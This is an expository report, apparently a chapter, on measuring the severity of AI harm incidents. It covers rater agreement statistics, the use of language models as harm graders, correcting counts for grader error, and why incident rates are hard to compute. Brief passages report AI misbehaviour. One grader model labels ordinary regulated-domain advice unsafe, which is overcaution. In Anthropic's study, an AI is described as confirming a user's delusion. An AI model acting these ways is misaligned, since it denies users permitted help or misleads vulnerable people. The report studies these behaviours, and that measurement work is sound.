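Raters A and B agree on 75 of 100 incidents, are one level apart on 20 and two levels apart on five. The average squared gap is (20 × 1 + 5 × 4)/100 = 0.40. To find the average expected by chance, suppose each rater assigned levels at random in the same proportions as before. A would then choose level 1 while B chose level 2 on 0.60 × 0.25 = 15% of incidents. Across all combinations, they would be one level apart on 37.5% of incidents and two levels apart on 18%, so the average squared gap would be 0.375 + 4 × 0.18 = 1.095. Kappa is 1 − 0.40/1.095 = 0.63.

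A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By the usual labels, which the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) also uses, agreement is slight up to 0.20, fair up to 0.40, moderate up to 0.60, substantial up to 0.80 and almost perfect above that.

Kappa depends on how disagreements are weighted. In this example, weighting by the plain gap instead of its square gives 0.59, and counting every disagreement equally gives 0.55, so the same ratings can count as "substantial" or "moderate" agreement. In *ERRORQUAKE* (2026), two AI judges graded language models' errors on a nine-level severity scale, and their kappa was 0.285 with plain-gap weights and 0.374 with squared-gap weights. Both are well below 0.6, which the paper gives as the typical target for high-stakes evaluation.

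*Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) proposes a relative standard instead, under which an AI judge should agree with experts about as well as the experts agree with one another. This is sensible if the experts agree well, but if they don't, the judge can meet the standard and still give unreliable ratings.

### What kappa can hide

Kappa can be low even when raters nearly always agree. Suppose two raters score 100 incidents. Both give level 1 to 92 incidents and level 2 to one, and they differ by one level on the other seven. They agree 93% of the time, but chance alone would produce about 91% agreement, so kappa is only 0.19. This matters for scales like MIT's, where an incident gets level 1 for every type of harm that nobody reported.

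Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, found the same effect in real data. They had six language models judge the safety of chatbot replies in six languages. They measured how consistent each model's verdicts were across languages with Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance. On replies about regulated advice and automated decisions, Command-A agreed with itself 98.7% of the time, but its alpha was 0.09. On replies about violence, crime and similar subjects, Llama agreed with itself 97.4% of the time and its alpha was 0.79. Command-A's high percentage mostly reflects how often it gave the same verdict regardless of the reply.

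Weighted kappa can also be high when raters never agree. If rater A spreads incidents evenly over levels 1 to 4 and rater B always goes one level higher, the average squared gap is 1, compared with 3.5 expected by chance. Kappa is therefore 0.71, or "substantial". The average signed difference between the raters, exactly one level, would reveal the problem. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) counts a model as well aligned with human graders only if its weighted kappa is near 1 and its average signed error is close to 0.

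A useful report therefore gives at least the raw agreement, the weighted kappa with its weights, the average signed difference, the number of cases, and any cases that one rater failed to grade. In *ERRORQUAKE*, one judge returned errors so often on answers from Phi-3.5-mini, a small model, that only 95 of the 4,000 answers had two scores.

### Anchor cases and the training of raters

An *anchor case* is a past incident with an agreed rating, used to check raters and tools. A good set covers every level and includes cases just above and below each boundary, because raters seldom disagree about obvious cases. It also gives the reason for each rating. The Replit deletion would be a good anchor for level 1, since almost every scheme treats it as minor. The images that Grok's users made would be a poor anchor until experts decide whether to rate single images or the whole pattern.

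*From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026) describes how a team at Microsoft reached agreed ratings. Two annotators independently graded 571 pairs of prompts and chatbot replies on a four-level scale of harm, then discussed their disagreements with two more reviewers until they reached a consensus. One of the original annotators used the resulting guidance to grade the remaining 679 pairs alone. This saved time, but it left more than half the labels to one person's judgement.

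New raters can learn from anchors in a similar way. They grade the anchor cases without seeing the agreed levels, discuss the reasons for any differences, and then grade a second set. If the agreed levels for four cases are 2, 3, 3 and 4, and a trainee gives 3, 3, 4 and 5, the trainee's ratings are 0.75 levels too high on average. It is better to find out which definitions the trainee is misreading than to subtract 0.75 from all later ratings, which would be a mistake because the levels of an ordinal scale need not be evenly spaced.

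Anchors also make it possible to separate a rater's habits from the severity of the incidents. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends the many-facet Rasch model, a relative of item response theory. Adapted to incidents, it is:

log-odds of level k rather than level k − 1 = s − r − τₖ

Here s is the incident's severity, r is the rater's reluctance to give high levels, and τₖ is the hurdle for reaching level k. The hurdles can be unevenly spaced. Suppose an incident has a severity of 2 and the hurdle for level 3 is 1.5. If a rater with a reluctance of 0 is choosing between levels 2 and 3, the log-odds of level 3 are 0.5, so the rater picks it about 62% of the time. A rater with a reluctance of 1 picks it only about 38% of the time. Nobody can estimate r if every rater sees different incidents, because low ratings could come from a reluctant rater or from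 mild incidents. Giving every rater some of the same anchors solves this.

It is best to keep some anchors secret, so that raters and the people who write prompts for AI graders can't tune their work to them. This is harder with language models, because their training data may describe a well-known incident and how others rated it.

### The MIT tracker's pipeline

MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to list the harms in each incident's reports and then grade their severity. The first version, by Mylius, also assessed whether the reports contained enough information and gave its analysis of each incident a confidence rating. That rating describes the quality of the evidence. It could be read as the probability that the severity level is correct only after someone had checked that, for example, experts agree with nine in ten of the levels marked 90% confident.

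In April 2025, Mylius estimated from spot-checks that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. Disagreement was more common in categories that depend on the wording of the reports than in those with numbers. The five levels replaced the original 0-to-10 scale that June, according to the AI Incident Tracker's *June 2025 Update* (2025). The estimate does not carry over to the new scale, because two points now cover half the range instead of a fifth.

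The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* page now describes the tool's agreement with expert consensus as similar to the agreement between two independent experts, and says an article will follow. The available figures come from the pilot study in the June 2026 update. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently read the reports on 10 incidents and rated each incident for 10 types of harm, then discussed their differences and settled on consensus ratings. Eight language models rated the same incidents with the same instructions, and the researchers compared the models' ratings with the consensus.

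The two reviewers' weighted kappa was 0.31 on severity, which is only "fair", and 0.56 on which risk tier of the EU AI Act an incident belonged to. Several models matched or exceeded the 0.31 with no changes to their instructions. The risk tiers were much harder for the models, and four of the eight did worse than chance. After the team added clarifications to the prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the reviewers on all five of the study's classifications. It was also the most consistent, giving the same answer an average of 94% of the time when the team repeated a run, compared with 69% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

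These results support less than the phrase "comparable to experts" suggests. The experts often disagreed about severity, so matching them was a low standard. Most of the ten types of harm probably did not occur in any given incident, which would produce many level 1 ratings. Such ratings tend to lower kappa, so the experts may have agreed more often than 0.31 implies. But ten incidents are too few to tell, even with 100 ratings, because ratings of the same incident are not independent.

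The comparison also favours the models. The human figure comes from comparing two reviewers, who both make mistakes, while the models' figures come from comparing each model with a consensus that has already removed some of those mistakes. A model exactly as accurate as one of the reviewers would therefore usually score higher. A fairer test would compare a third expert, who had no part in the discussion, with the same consensus.

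The team also tested its prompt clarifications on the same 10 incidents it had used to write them, so the improvement may not carry over to other incidents. It plans a larger study and will hold back some human-reviewed incidents to check later versions. Until then, the tracker is an interim instrument. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, the project's main page, still stated in November 2026 that the team had not completed a systematic validation study.

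A second study, which Mylius co-wrote, had similar results with more raters. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, used Claude 3.5 Haiku to decide whether reported incidents matched a precise question, such as whether a self-driving car had been involved in an injury or property damage. Three people rated the cases on self-driving cars and four rated cases about chatbots and self-harm. These are the average kappas:

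| Decision | Between people | Between model and people |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars: does the incident match? | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Chatbots: does the incident match? | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Self-driving cars: did the specified harm occur? | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Chatbots: did the specified harm occur? | 0.87 | 0.83 |

The model did well on the overall decision. Whether the harm had occurred is the part closest to severity, and there the model did much worse than people for self-driving cars but about as well for chatbots. One rater agreed perfectly with the model on chatbots, and Mengesha and colleagues suspect the model's labels may have leaked during rating. They call the exercise a sanity check.

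### How language models grade harm

Studies of language models as graders have found several consistent errors. Some of these studies cover school essays or medical scores instead of harm, but their graders use the same kind of ordered scale.

AI judges differ in strictness far more than trained human raters do. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured this on a public collection of student essays. Two trained human raters differed in average strictness by 0.7% to 1.0% of the score range, while the spread among AI judges was 15% to 33%. On a five-level severity scale, these differences would be about 0.04 levels for people and 0.6 to 1.3 levels for AI judges. If the pattern holds for incidents, switching models could move the average rating by a whole level.

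Models also avoid the ends of the scale. On another set of essays, scored from 0 to 1,000, the AI judges averaged 62 points too high on the weakest fifth and 216 points too low on the strongest fifth. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites earlier studies that found the same tendency. In incident ratings, this would understate catastrophes and overstate nuisances, and an average over all incidents could hide both errors. Some models use only a few of the available scores. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) found that a judge with a scale from 0 to 100 used only about ten values. Moving a threshold within the gap between two adjacent values would not change which incidents exceeded it.

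Graders are more reliable on obvious harm than on harm that depends on context. In Vishnubhotla and colleagues' study, the graders differed little on replies about violence but sharply on advice in fields such as finance. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of that advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give advice in regulated fields at all. Better instructions could settle this disagreement because it is about standards rather than a misreading of the text.

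Hu and colleagues tested GPT-5 on Microsoft's human-labelled data, which covers four kinds of harm. When grading users' prompts, the model found 92% of the harmful ones, and 82% of those it flagged were harmful. When grading chatbots' replies, it found only 48% of the harmful ones, and only 23% of its flags were correct. Nearly half of its errors on replies involved educational or explanatory text, and most of the rest came from reacting to alarming words in harmless text. Adding examples to the grading prompt helped little. An incident report also describes harm without being harmful itself, so graders might make similar mistakes with reports.

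Some validation studies test only part of a severity scale. *MHSafeEval* (2026) used a model to grade harm in counselling conversations on a scale with several levels, and two experts reviewed 100 samples. The model and the experts agreed on 78% to 87% of cases, with kappas of 0.33 to 0.39. But the experts judged only whether each reply was harmful, so the study doesn't show whether the model can tell a level 3 from a level 5.

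### Correcting a count for the grader's errors

If a grader's error rates are known, they can be used to correct a total even though nobody knows which individual ratings are wrong. Let a "severe" incident be one at level 3 or above. *Sensitivity* is the share of truly severe incidents that the grader rates as severe, and *specificity* is the share of the others that it correctly rates as not severe. The share that the grader reports as severe is made up of correct detections and false alarms:

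observed share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to AI judges. Suppose a grader with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 rates 10% of incidents as severe. The true share is (0.10 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.05/0.75, or about 6.7%. Among 1,000 incidents, 67 are severe. The grader flags 53 of these and 47 of the other 933, so almost half of its flags are false.

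False alarms matter most when severe incidents are rare, as *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows for online content that breaks a platform's rules. If only 1% of incidents were severe, the same grader would report 5.75%, nearly six times the true rate.

The Microsoft data show how much a small error in estimating specificity can change the corrected rate. GPT-5 made 5,000 decisions about replies, of which 146 were harmful. It found 70 of these and wrongly flagged 233 others, so it reported 6.1% as harmful when the true figure was 2.9%. Correcting the 6.1% with error rates from the same data necessarily gives 2.9%, so it doesn't test the formula. In practice the error rates would come from a separate sample and would be slightly off. The model's specificity was 0.952. An estimate of 0.94 would give a corrected share of 0.1%, and an estimate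 of 0.96 would give 4.7%.

Lee and colleagues therefore calculate a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in the error rates. Suppose the grader in the first example rated 1,000 incidents, and its error rates came from 100 severe and 100 milder cases that people had also rated. Their method would give a 95% interval for the true share of 0% to about 12%, which is too wide to be of much use. If people rated 1,000 milder cases instead of 100, the interval would narrow to about 4% to 10%. Milder cases are more informative than severe ones here because false alarms cause most of the uncertainty.

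The method still works if the sample contains a higher share of severe cases than the database does, which helps because severe cases are scarce. But the grader has to make the same kinds of error in both. We would learn little about its errors on psychological harm from a sample of car crashes. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the formula also becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1. When they add up to exactly 1, the grader is no better than chance and the formula divides by zero.

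An insensitive grader can also report nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge that caught about a fifth of the types of defect in a commercial AI agent's conversations. In one case it flagged no defects, so the correction had no detections to use. Suppose a grader with a known sensitivity of 0.2 flags none of 1,000 incidents. By the rule of three, the share it would flag could be up to 0.3%, so the true share could be up to 1.5%. Even this bound fails if the grader always misses one kind of harm, as it might if its instructions don't mention that harm.

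Some researchers start by measuring a grader's *precision*, the share of its flags that are correct. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026) had three language models sort 6,639 incidents into 20 categories of security risk. A reviewer judged 1,200 of the incidents, recording each verdict before seeing the models' answers. Precision ranged from 93% in the best categories to 13% in the worst, a narrow category of attacks on the databases that AI systems search.

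The true number of cases is the number of flags multiplied by the precision and divided by the sensitivity. But precision falls as the harm becomes rarer, as it would for OpenAI's judges of ChatGPT conversations, so a precision figure from one year can be wrong the next even if the grader hasn't changed. All 323 of Lambros and Wilson's direct checks of precision concerned technical security reports, not the 342 incidents from a database of AI harms. They had no measured sensitivity for those harm reports in 16 of the 20 categories, so they assumed it was around 1%. This assumption can multiply a count a hundredfold, so it deserves more attention than the count.

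These corrections apply to totals and can't fix an individual rating, so a regulator who has to act on one incident should have a person read the report.

### What to record about the instrument

Readers can use a severity rating only if they know what produced it. Most of the relevant guidance concerns tests of AI models, but much of it applies to rating tools too. Under NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, organisations should document risks they can't measure (Measure 1.1), and evaluate and document how well their measurement methods work (Measure 2.13). In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST invited comments until 31 March 2026 on a draft guide meant to make evaluations more valid, transparent and reproducible. In August, NIST (2026) asked for comments on another draft, which ANSI (2026) describes as a four-stage method for organisations to build their own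 evaluations.

The eight fields below would cover a rating instrument. The middle column shows how the record for MIT's tracker might look.

| Field | Entry for the MIT tracker | Basis for the field |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To compare reported incidents by type and severity of harm | Mengesha and colleagues define the question before they count |
| Range and known ceiling | Levels 1 to 5, with nothing above a million deaths or $100 billion | Saturated benchmarks and the nuclear scale's level 7 |
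| Categories left out | Diffuse harms such as the displacement of workers | NIST's Measure 1.1 |
| Raters | Two reviewers for 10 incidents, a language model for about 1,600 | Hu and colleagues report how many labels had two annotators |
| Model and prompt version | Claude Sonnet 4 in June 2026, with a new model and prompt planned | Mengesha and colleagues log the exact model for each run |
| Agreement figures | 0.31 between experts on severity, none for the three newest categories | NIST's Measure 2.13 |
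| Status | Interim | MIT AI Risk Initiative says validation is incomplete |
| Condition for retiring it | Agreement with held-back cases falls below that of a new expert | No standard rule, so this one is a suggestion |

The exact model version is easy to leave out of the record. Mylius's first pipeline used "the latest version of Claude Sonnet", so a new release could have changed the ratings even if the tracker's code stayed the same. The prompt needs a version number too, because the pilot showed that clearer instructions could noticeably improve a model's ratings.

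There is least guidance on when to retire an instrument. NAAIMES (2026), a network of national AI institutes, published best practices for evaluations, but they don't cover the interpretation of results. It is best to choose the condition for retirement before anyone has a reason to keep using the instrument. Besides falling agreement, reasonable conditions would be that the share of incidents rated at the top level or as "Other" exceeds a set limit, or that the developer withdraws the model.

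Each rating also needs its own record. The European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), a draft template, is a good model. It has separate fields for the date of the incident, when someone detected it, and when the manufacturer realised it had to report it. It also records whether the report is initial, a follow-up or final. Ratings could use the same labels so that readers don't mistake a first estimate for a settled one. The template has a version number, 1.0.0, and the record of each rating should likewise include the version of the instrument used. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*, the Commission has a separate template for the most powerful general-purpose models.

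### When the instrument changes

The tracker's scale now has 13 categories of harm, up from 10. Suppose the database received 100 incidents both last year and this year. Each year, 15 reached level 3 or above in one of the original categories, and another 12 reached it only for psychological harm, one of the three new categories. If last year's incidents were rated on 10 categories and this year's on 13, the share of serious incidents would appear to rise from 15% to 27%, even though only the scale changed.

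One of the tracker's charts shows each incident's highest rating in any category. Adding a category can raise this rating or leave it unchanged but never lower it, so the error is always in the same direction.

The best remedy is to re-rate the old incidents with the new version. MIT's team did this in June 2025, when it introduced the five levels, and according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's timeline page, all incidents in the database now have ratings on the 13-category scale. Re-rating with a language model takes little human time, whereas people would need 800 hours to rate the tracker's 1,600 incidents at half an hour each.

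If re-rating every incident is impractical, the team can apply the old and new versions of the instrument to the same sample, much as METR scored the same models on its old and new tasks. If 15% of the sample is rated serious under the old version and 27% under the new one, the team can tell how much of a later rise to attribute to the change in instrument. The sample should span several years, because the share of incidents that involve psychological harm may be changing.

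A change of model needs the same treatment, and it is best not to change the model and the categories together. A team that must change both can rate the sample four times, once with each combination of old and new model and old and new categories, to see how much each change contributed. Nadaf declines to compare rates from different runs of an AI judge because the runs also used different questions. Avoiding such comparisons is a sensible default for anyone who has not rated a common sample.

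Re-rating can't recover details that nobody reported. A journalist who covered a chatbot's bad advice in 2021 may not have asked whether the user became depressed, and the tracker gives level 1 to any harm the reports don't mention. Old incidents would then look milder than recent ones on the new categories, even when the same model rates both. Recording "not assessable" instead of level 1 would leave gaps in the data but avoid an apparent rise in severity caused only by reporters asking new questions.

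## Can severity ratings be added up into rates and trends?

People who read incident databases often want to know whether harm from AI is getting worse. *Time* magazine and the 2026 World Disasters Report have both used results from MIT's AI Incident Tracker to describe trends, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative. But severity scales don't help with the two steps needed to turn ratings into a trend, which are combining ratings at different levels into one figure and then adjusting for the growing use of AI.

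### Two sets with the same average

Suppose set A has nine incidents at level 2 and one at level 5, and set B has seven at level 2 and three at level 3. The levels add up to 23 in both sets, so the average is 2.3 in both. The average treats every step on the scale as equally large, which an ordinal scale doesn't promise. If each level is ten times as bad as the one below, as the nuclear scale intends, set A is about 27 times worse than set B:

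| Assumed step between levels | Total harm in set A | Total harm in set B | A divided by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal steps (1, 2, 3, 4, 5) | 23 | 23 | 1 |
| Each level twice as bad | 34 | 26 | 1.3 |
| Each level 10 times as bad | 10,090 | 370 | 27 |
| Each level 100 times as bad | 100,000,900 | 30,700 | about 3,300 |

Most levels on MIT's financial scale span a factor of 100, so the last row is not far-fetched.

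Some comparisons hold no matter how much harm separates the levels. If one set has at least as large a share of incidents as another at or above every level, and a larger share at or above at least one, its average harm must be higher. Sets A and B fail this test because B has a larger share at level 3 or above (30% against 10%) and A has a larger share at level 4 or above (10% against none), so the order of the levels alone doesn't show which set is worse. A database that published the share of incidents at or above each level would let readers make this comparison. Where it has deaths or dollar losses for each incident, it can add those up directly.

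### A score built from ranks

*AI Harmonics* proposes a score, AIH, for data that show order but not magnitude. The score ranks types of harm, such as physical or financial, by who suffers them. The researchers used 816 expert annotations of incidents from AIAAIC, a public database of AI controversies. They ranked nine groups from artists and content creators (1) to the general public (9), with workers at 5, users at 6 and vulnerable groups at 7, and counted how often each type of harm affected each group.

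They then drew a curve for each type of harm. Its horizontal axis is the cumulative share of annotations, starting with the lowest-ranked group, and its vertical axis is the group's rank divided by the number of groups, M. AIH is the area under the curve. Working out the area gives a simple formula:

AIH = (average rank − 0.5)/M

Political and economic harm scored highest at 0.85, an average rank of about 8.2 out of 9. Physical harm scored 0.73 (average rank 7.1), and financial and business harm scored lowest at 0.51 (average rank 5.1).

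The formula shows that AIH is the average rank in different units, so it has the same weakness as the average level. With five severity levels, AIH is 0.36 for both set A and set B. The researchers prove that AIH and the Criticality Index, an older measure from cyber risk, are linear functions of each other, so the two had to agree. They nevertheless took the close match as support for AIH.

AIH also reflects little of how bad any incident was. A bruised user and a user who died count the same, because both are users. Political harm came first largely because it fell on the public and on governments, which the researchers had ranked highest. They call their ranking illustrative and let others choose a different one, but the score for political harm ranges from 0.13 to 0.86 depending on the ranking.

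They also tested smaller changes by swapping neighbouring groups at random, up to five times. The ranking of harms hardly changed, with rank correlations of 0.97 or more. This was a mild test, since it takes 36 such swaps to reverse an order of nine groups. It shows that small disagreements about the order of groups have little effect on the ranking of harms. But people who disagree about whether harm to the public outranks harm to vulnerable groups may disagree about much else too.

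### Measuring how unevenly incidents are spread

Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, applied AIH directly to severity levels and then added a second method. They used 1,498 incidents from MIT's tracker, each rated from 0 to 5 on ten types of harm. Each type has three ratings, for direct harm, indirect harm and harm inferred from the description, for a total of 44,940 ratings.

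The second method extends the Lorenz curve, which economists use to show how unequally a population shares its income. The Gini coefficient summarises that curve in one number, from 0 if everyone has the same income to nearly 1 if one person has everything. For each type of harm, Giudici and colleagues made a table that counts the incidents at each level from 1 to 5 (the rows) for each of the three kinds of rating (the columns). They then took every possible group of rows and plotted its share of the rows and its share of each column's total as a point. The shape that encloses all these points is the *Lorenz zonoid*, which grows as the incidents become concentrated in fewer levels. Two measures related to the Gini coefficient quantify this concentration.

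The two methods put the types of harm in nearly opposite orders. Here are six of the ten:

| Type of harm | AIH for direct harm | Average level this implies | Crowding index (relative distance-Gini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious content | 0.359 | 1.65 | 0.359 |
| Civil rights | 0.316 | 1.40 | 0.370 |
| Financial | 0.306 | 1.34 | 0.391 |
| Democracy | 0.274 | 1.14 | 0.420 |
| Physical | 0.273 | 1.14 | 0.438 |
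| Environmental | 0.250 | 1.00 | 0.461 |

Environmental harm tops the crowding index because nearly all its ratings are at level 1. If every incident had the same rating, the index would be 0.462 whether that rating was 1 or 5. Shuffling the levels wouldn't change the index, so it doesn't depend on the order of the scale. The tracker counts unreported harm as level 1, so environmental harm probably ranks first because few reports mention it.

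Giudici and colleagues warn that a high index value doesn't mean greater severity or more people affected, and they recommend using the index together with AIH and other evidence. But they also suggest that the highest-ranked types may deserve closer examination. A regulator who took this suggestion literally would start with the harms that incidents in the database almost never cause. The index is better suited to showing whether one typical incident can represent the rest of its type.

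### Why a rising count is hard to read

A better way of combining levels would still leave the problem of use. The number of incidents in a database is roughly a product:

reported incidents = uses of AI × failures per use × share of failures reported

If AI systems are used a billion times, one use in a million fails and 20% of failures are reported, the database gets 200 incidents. Doubling any of the three figures gives 400, and the count alone can't show which one doubled. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, calls this the most important unsolved measurement problem in the field. The *denominator* is the number of opportunities for harm, and dividing the count by it gives a rate.

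The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The annual figure had stayed below 100 until 2022. Human editors review each submission, which improves the quality of the records, but they rely heavily on English-language media and prominent cases. The OECD's automated monitor covers more languages and found 435 incidents in January 2026 alone. Both counts rise steeply, but both draw on news coverage, so they could share the same bias.

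The editors' choices also affect the count. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reports that the AI Incident Database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026. At least 15 came from Kosovo, because Atherton, who edits the database, noticed reports of fake election videos there and searched the local press for earlier cases. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. The batch also includes a wrongful arrest from 2021, which raises that year's count five years later. Multiplying 148 by four would therefore not give an annual figure comparable with the 362 for 2025.

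Collecting reports of AI incidents from more kinds of sources would make the trend look worse for a while, because the number of recorded incidents would jump even if AI systems caused no more harm than before. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, note that existing AI incident databases are voluntary and lack support from industry and government. Most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society. They contrast this with reports of pesticide poisoning in the United States, which come from farm workers, poison control centres, doctors, laboratories and state governments.

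Analysts have tried two substitutes for the missing denominator. The first is the total amount of AI news, and the OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of it while attracting more media attention. This measure allows for growing interest in AI, but a surge of articles about stock prices would also lower it, even if harm did not fall. The second is a survey of organisations by Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey. The share that reported any AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025, although the AI Incident Database grew by more than half. Among organisations that had incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%. The survey has a proper denominator, the organisations that answered, but it counts only incidents they noticed and were willing to admit, and it leaves out China.

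### Crashes per mile, and harder cases

Self-driving vehicles are the exception, because companies have to report crashes to the US road safety regulator and vehicles record how far they drive. If there are 100 crashes in 50 million miles one year and 150 crashes in 100 million miles the next, the count has risen by half but the rate has fallen from 2 to 1.5 crashes per million miles. Comparisons between companies still need care, because a mile on an empty motorway is easier to drive than a mile in a city centre.

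Santoro finds no denominator equivalent to the mile for most other harms. For deepfakes, it could be the number of synthetic files, the number of people who see them, or the number of situations in which the files could do damage, but nobody keeps a register of any of these. In hiring, an estimated 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants, but the relevant denominator is the number of hiring decisions AI influences, which employers don't have to disclose.

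Hospitals have several possible denominators, and each gives a different rate. Suppose AI contributes to 10 injuries among 1,000 patients, and that each patient's stay involves five decisions in which a doctor uses AI advice and 200 automatic outputs that mostly run in the background:

| Denominator | Number | Injury rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays involving AI | 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Decisions made with AI advice | 5,000 | 1 in 500 |
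| Individual AI outputs | 200,000 | 1 in 20,000 |

A company that sells the software would presumably prefer the last row. Santoro thinks AI-informed decisions could in principle be counted if hospital records consistently flagged them. But a rate of injuries per decision wouldn't show that AI caused the injuries. That would require a comparison with similar patients whose doctors worked without AI. He also wants separate rates by race, gender and insurance status, because a low overall rate can hide a high one for a small group.

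### Shares of users in distress

AI companies know how many people use their products, so they can calculate rates that outsiders can't. OpenAI published some in October 2025, in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The last column uses the 800 million weekly users assumed in The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*:

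| Sign in a given week | Share of users | Share of messages | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (includes implicit signs) | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

Gomez and colleagues describe the 0.07% as including suicidal thoughts, but OpenAI counts those separately. Some users appear in more than one row, so the total is between 0.15%, if the groups overlap completely, and 0.37%, if they don't overlap.

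A weekly share also can't be turned into a yearly one. If 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania each week, the share affected over a year could be anywhere from 0.07%, if they are the same people every week, to 3.6%, if they are different people each week.

False alarms matter here, as they do for other rare harms. If the detector wrongly flagged one healthy user in 5,000, these users would make up nearly 30% of the 0.07%. OpenAI accepts some false alarms to catch more real cases, but its announcement doesn't include the error rates needed to correct for them.

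More importantly, the shares measure distress among users, whatever its cause. OpenAI estimates that an update to GPT-5 cut responses that fell short of its standards by 65% in challenging mental health conversations. That could greatly reduce the harm ChatGPT does without changing the 0.07%, because the same people would still arrive in distress. To track the harm, OpenAI would have to publish how many users in distress got a bad response.

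### Anthropic's 1.5 million conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 for *disempowerment potential*, a conversation's potential to leave users with false beliefs, replace their own value judgements, or lead them to act against their values. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed irrelevant conversations such as routine coding. Claude Opus 4.5 then graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each of the three kinds of potential.

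Severe potential for false beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. An example is an AI confirming a user's delusion about a government plot. For the other two kinds, Anthropic reports rates of about one in 2,100 for value judgements and one in 6,000 for actions. Rates varied widely by topic, with moderate or severe potential of some kind in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but under 1% of those about software development.

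The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as users who regretted sending a message that Claude had written for them. They found signs of users adopting false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and acting against their values in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, since people who regret following an AI's advice may never go back to tell it.

The checks on the graders were limited. The screening model kept almost 90% of the conversations rated moderate or severe and missed the rest. Over 95% of Opus's grades were within one level of a human's, but this is easy to achieve on a four-level scale, because a grader that called everything "mild" would be off by more than one level only on the severe cases.

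Sharma and colleagues also found that moderate and severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. This trend comes from conversations that users rated with a thumbs up or down, not from the 1.5 million conversations, which cover a single week. The mix of rated conversations may have changed over that period. Suppose 20 of 1,000 rated conversations are disempowering, or 2%. If better models lead to 400 fewer complaints about simple mistakes, the share rises to 20 of 600, or 3.3%, even though the number of disempowering conversations is the same. Anthropic lists this as one of several possible explanations and can't say which is right.

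### Why the two results don't combine

OpenAI's 0.07% is a share of users and Anthropic's 0.076% is a share of conversations, so the two can't be compared directly. Suppose 100,000 people each have ten conversations a week, and 760 of the million conversations (0.076%) are severe. If each severe conversation belongs to a different person, 0.76% of users are affected. If they all belong to 76 people who had only severe conversations, 0.076% of users are affected. Converting one figure into the other would require knowing how the severe conversations are spread among users.

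They also measure different things. OpenAI looked for signs of illness in the user, while Anthropic's 0.076% concerns what the AI might lead the user to believe. An AI can lead a healthy user to a false belief, or respond to a user with psychosis without doing so. The closest match to OpenAI's figures in Anthropic's study is severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, which appeared in about one conversation in 300, but that is still a share of conversations and covers more than psychosis and mania. Each company also used its own definitions and detector on its own customers.

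### Alarms for abnormal change

Harms like these are ongoing. Gomez and colleagues propose an alarm for them that uses a form of *tolerance-based monitoring*, which they borrow from finance. Banks always lose some money to fraud, so they compare losses with a baseline and escalate only when losses exceed a set tolerance. For AI, the alarm could respond to changes in how common a harm is, how severe it is or whom it affects.

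Suppose a company checks a random million users each week and normally finds signs of psychosis or mania in 700 of them. Chance alone would make that number vary by about 26, the square root of 700. An alarm set three times this variation above 700 would go off at about 780 users, or 0.078%. With a sample of only 10,000 users, the company would expect seven cases and the alarm would go off at about 15, so the rate would have to roughly double to trigger it.

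Gomez and colleagues put three steps in order:

1. **Agree on categories.** Companies can't compare or pool "signs of psychosis" and "disempowerment potential". Banks could monitor operational losses in this way only after they had agreed on types of loss and reported them consistently.
2. **Measure continuously.** The published figures from OpenAI and Anthropic are snapshots. OpenAI warns that its later measurements may not be comparable, because its tools keep changing, and a new detector could set off an alarm or hide a real rise.
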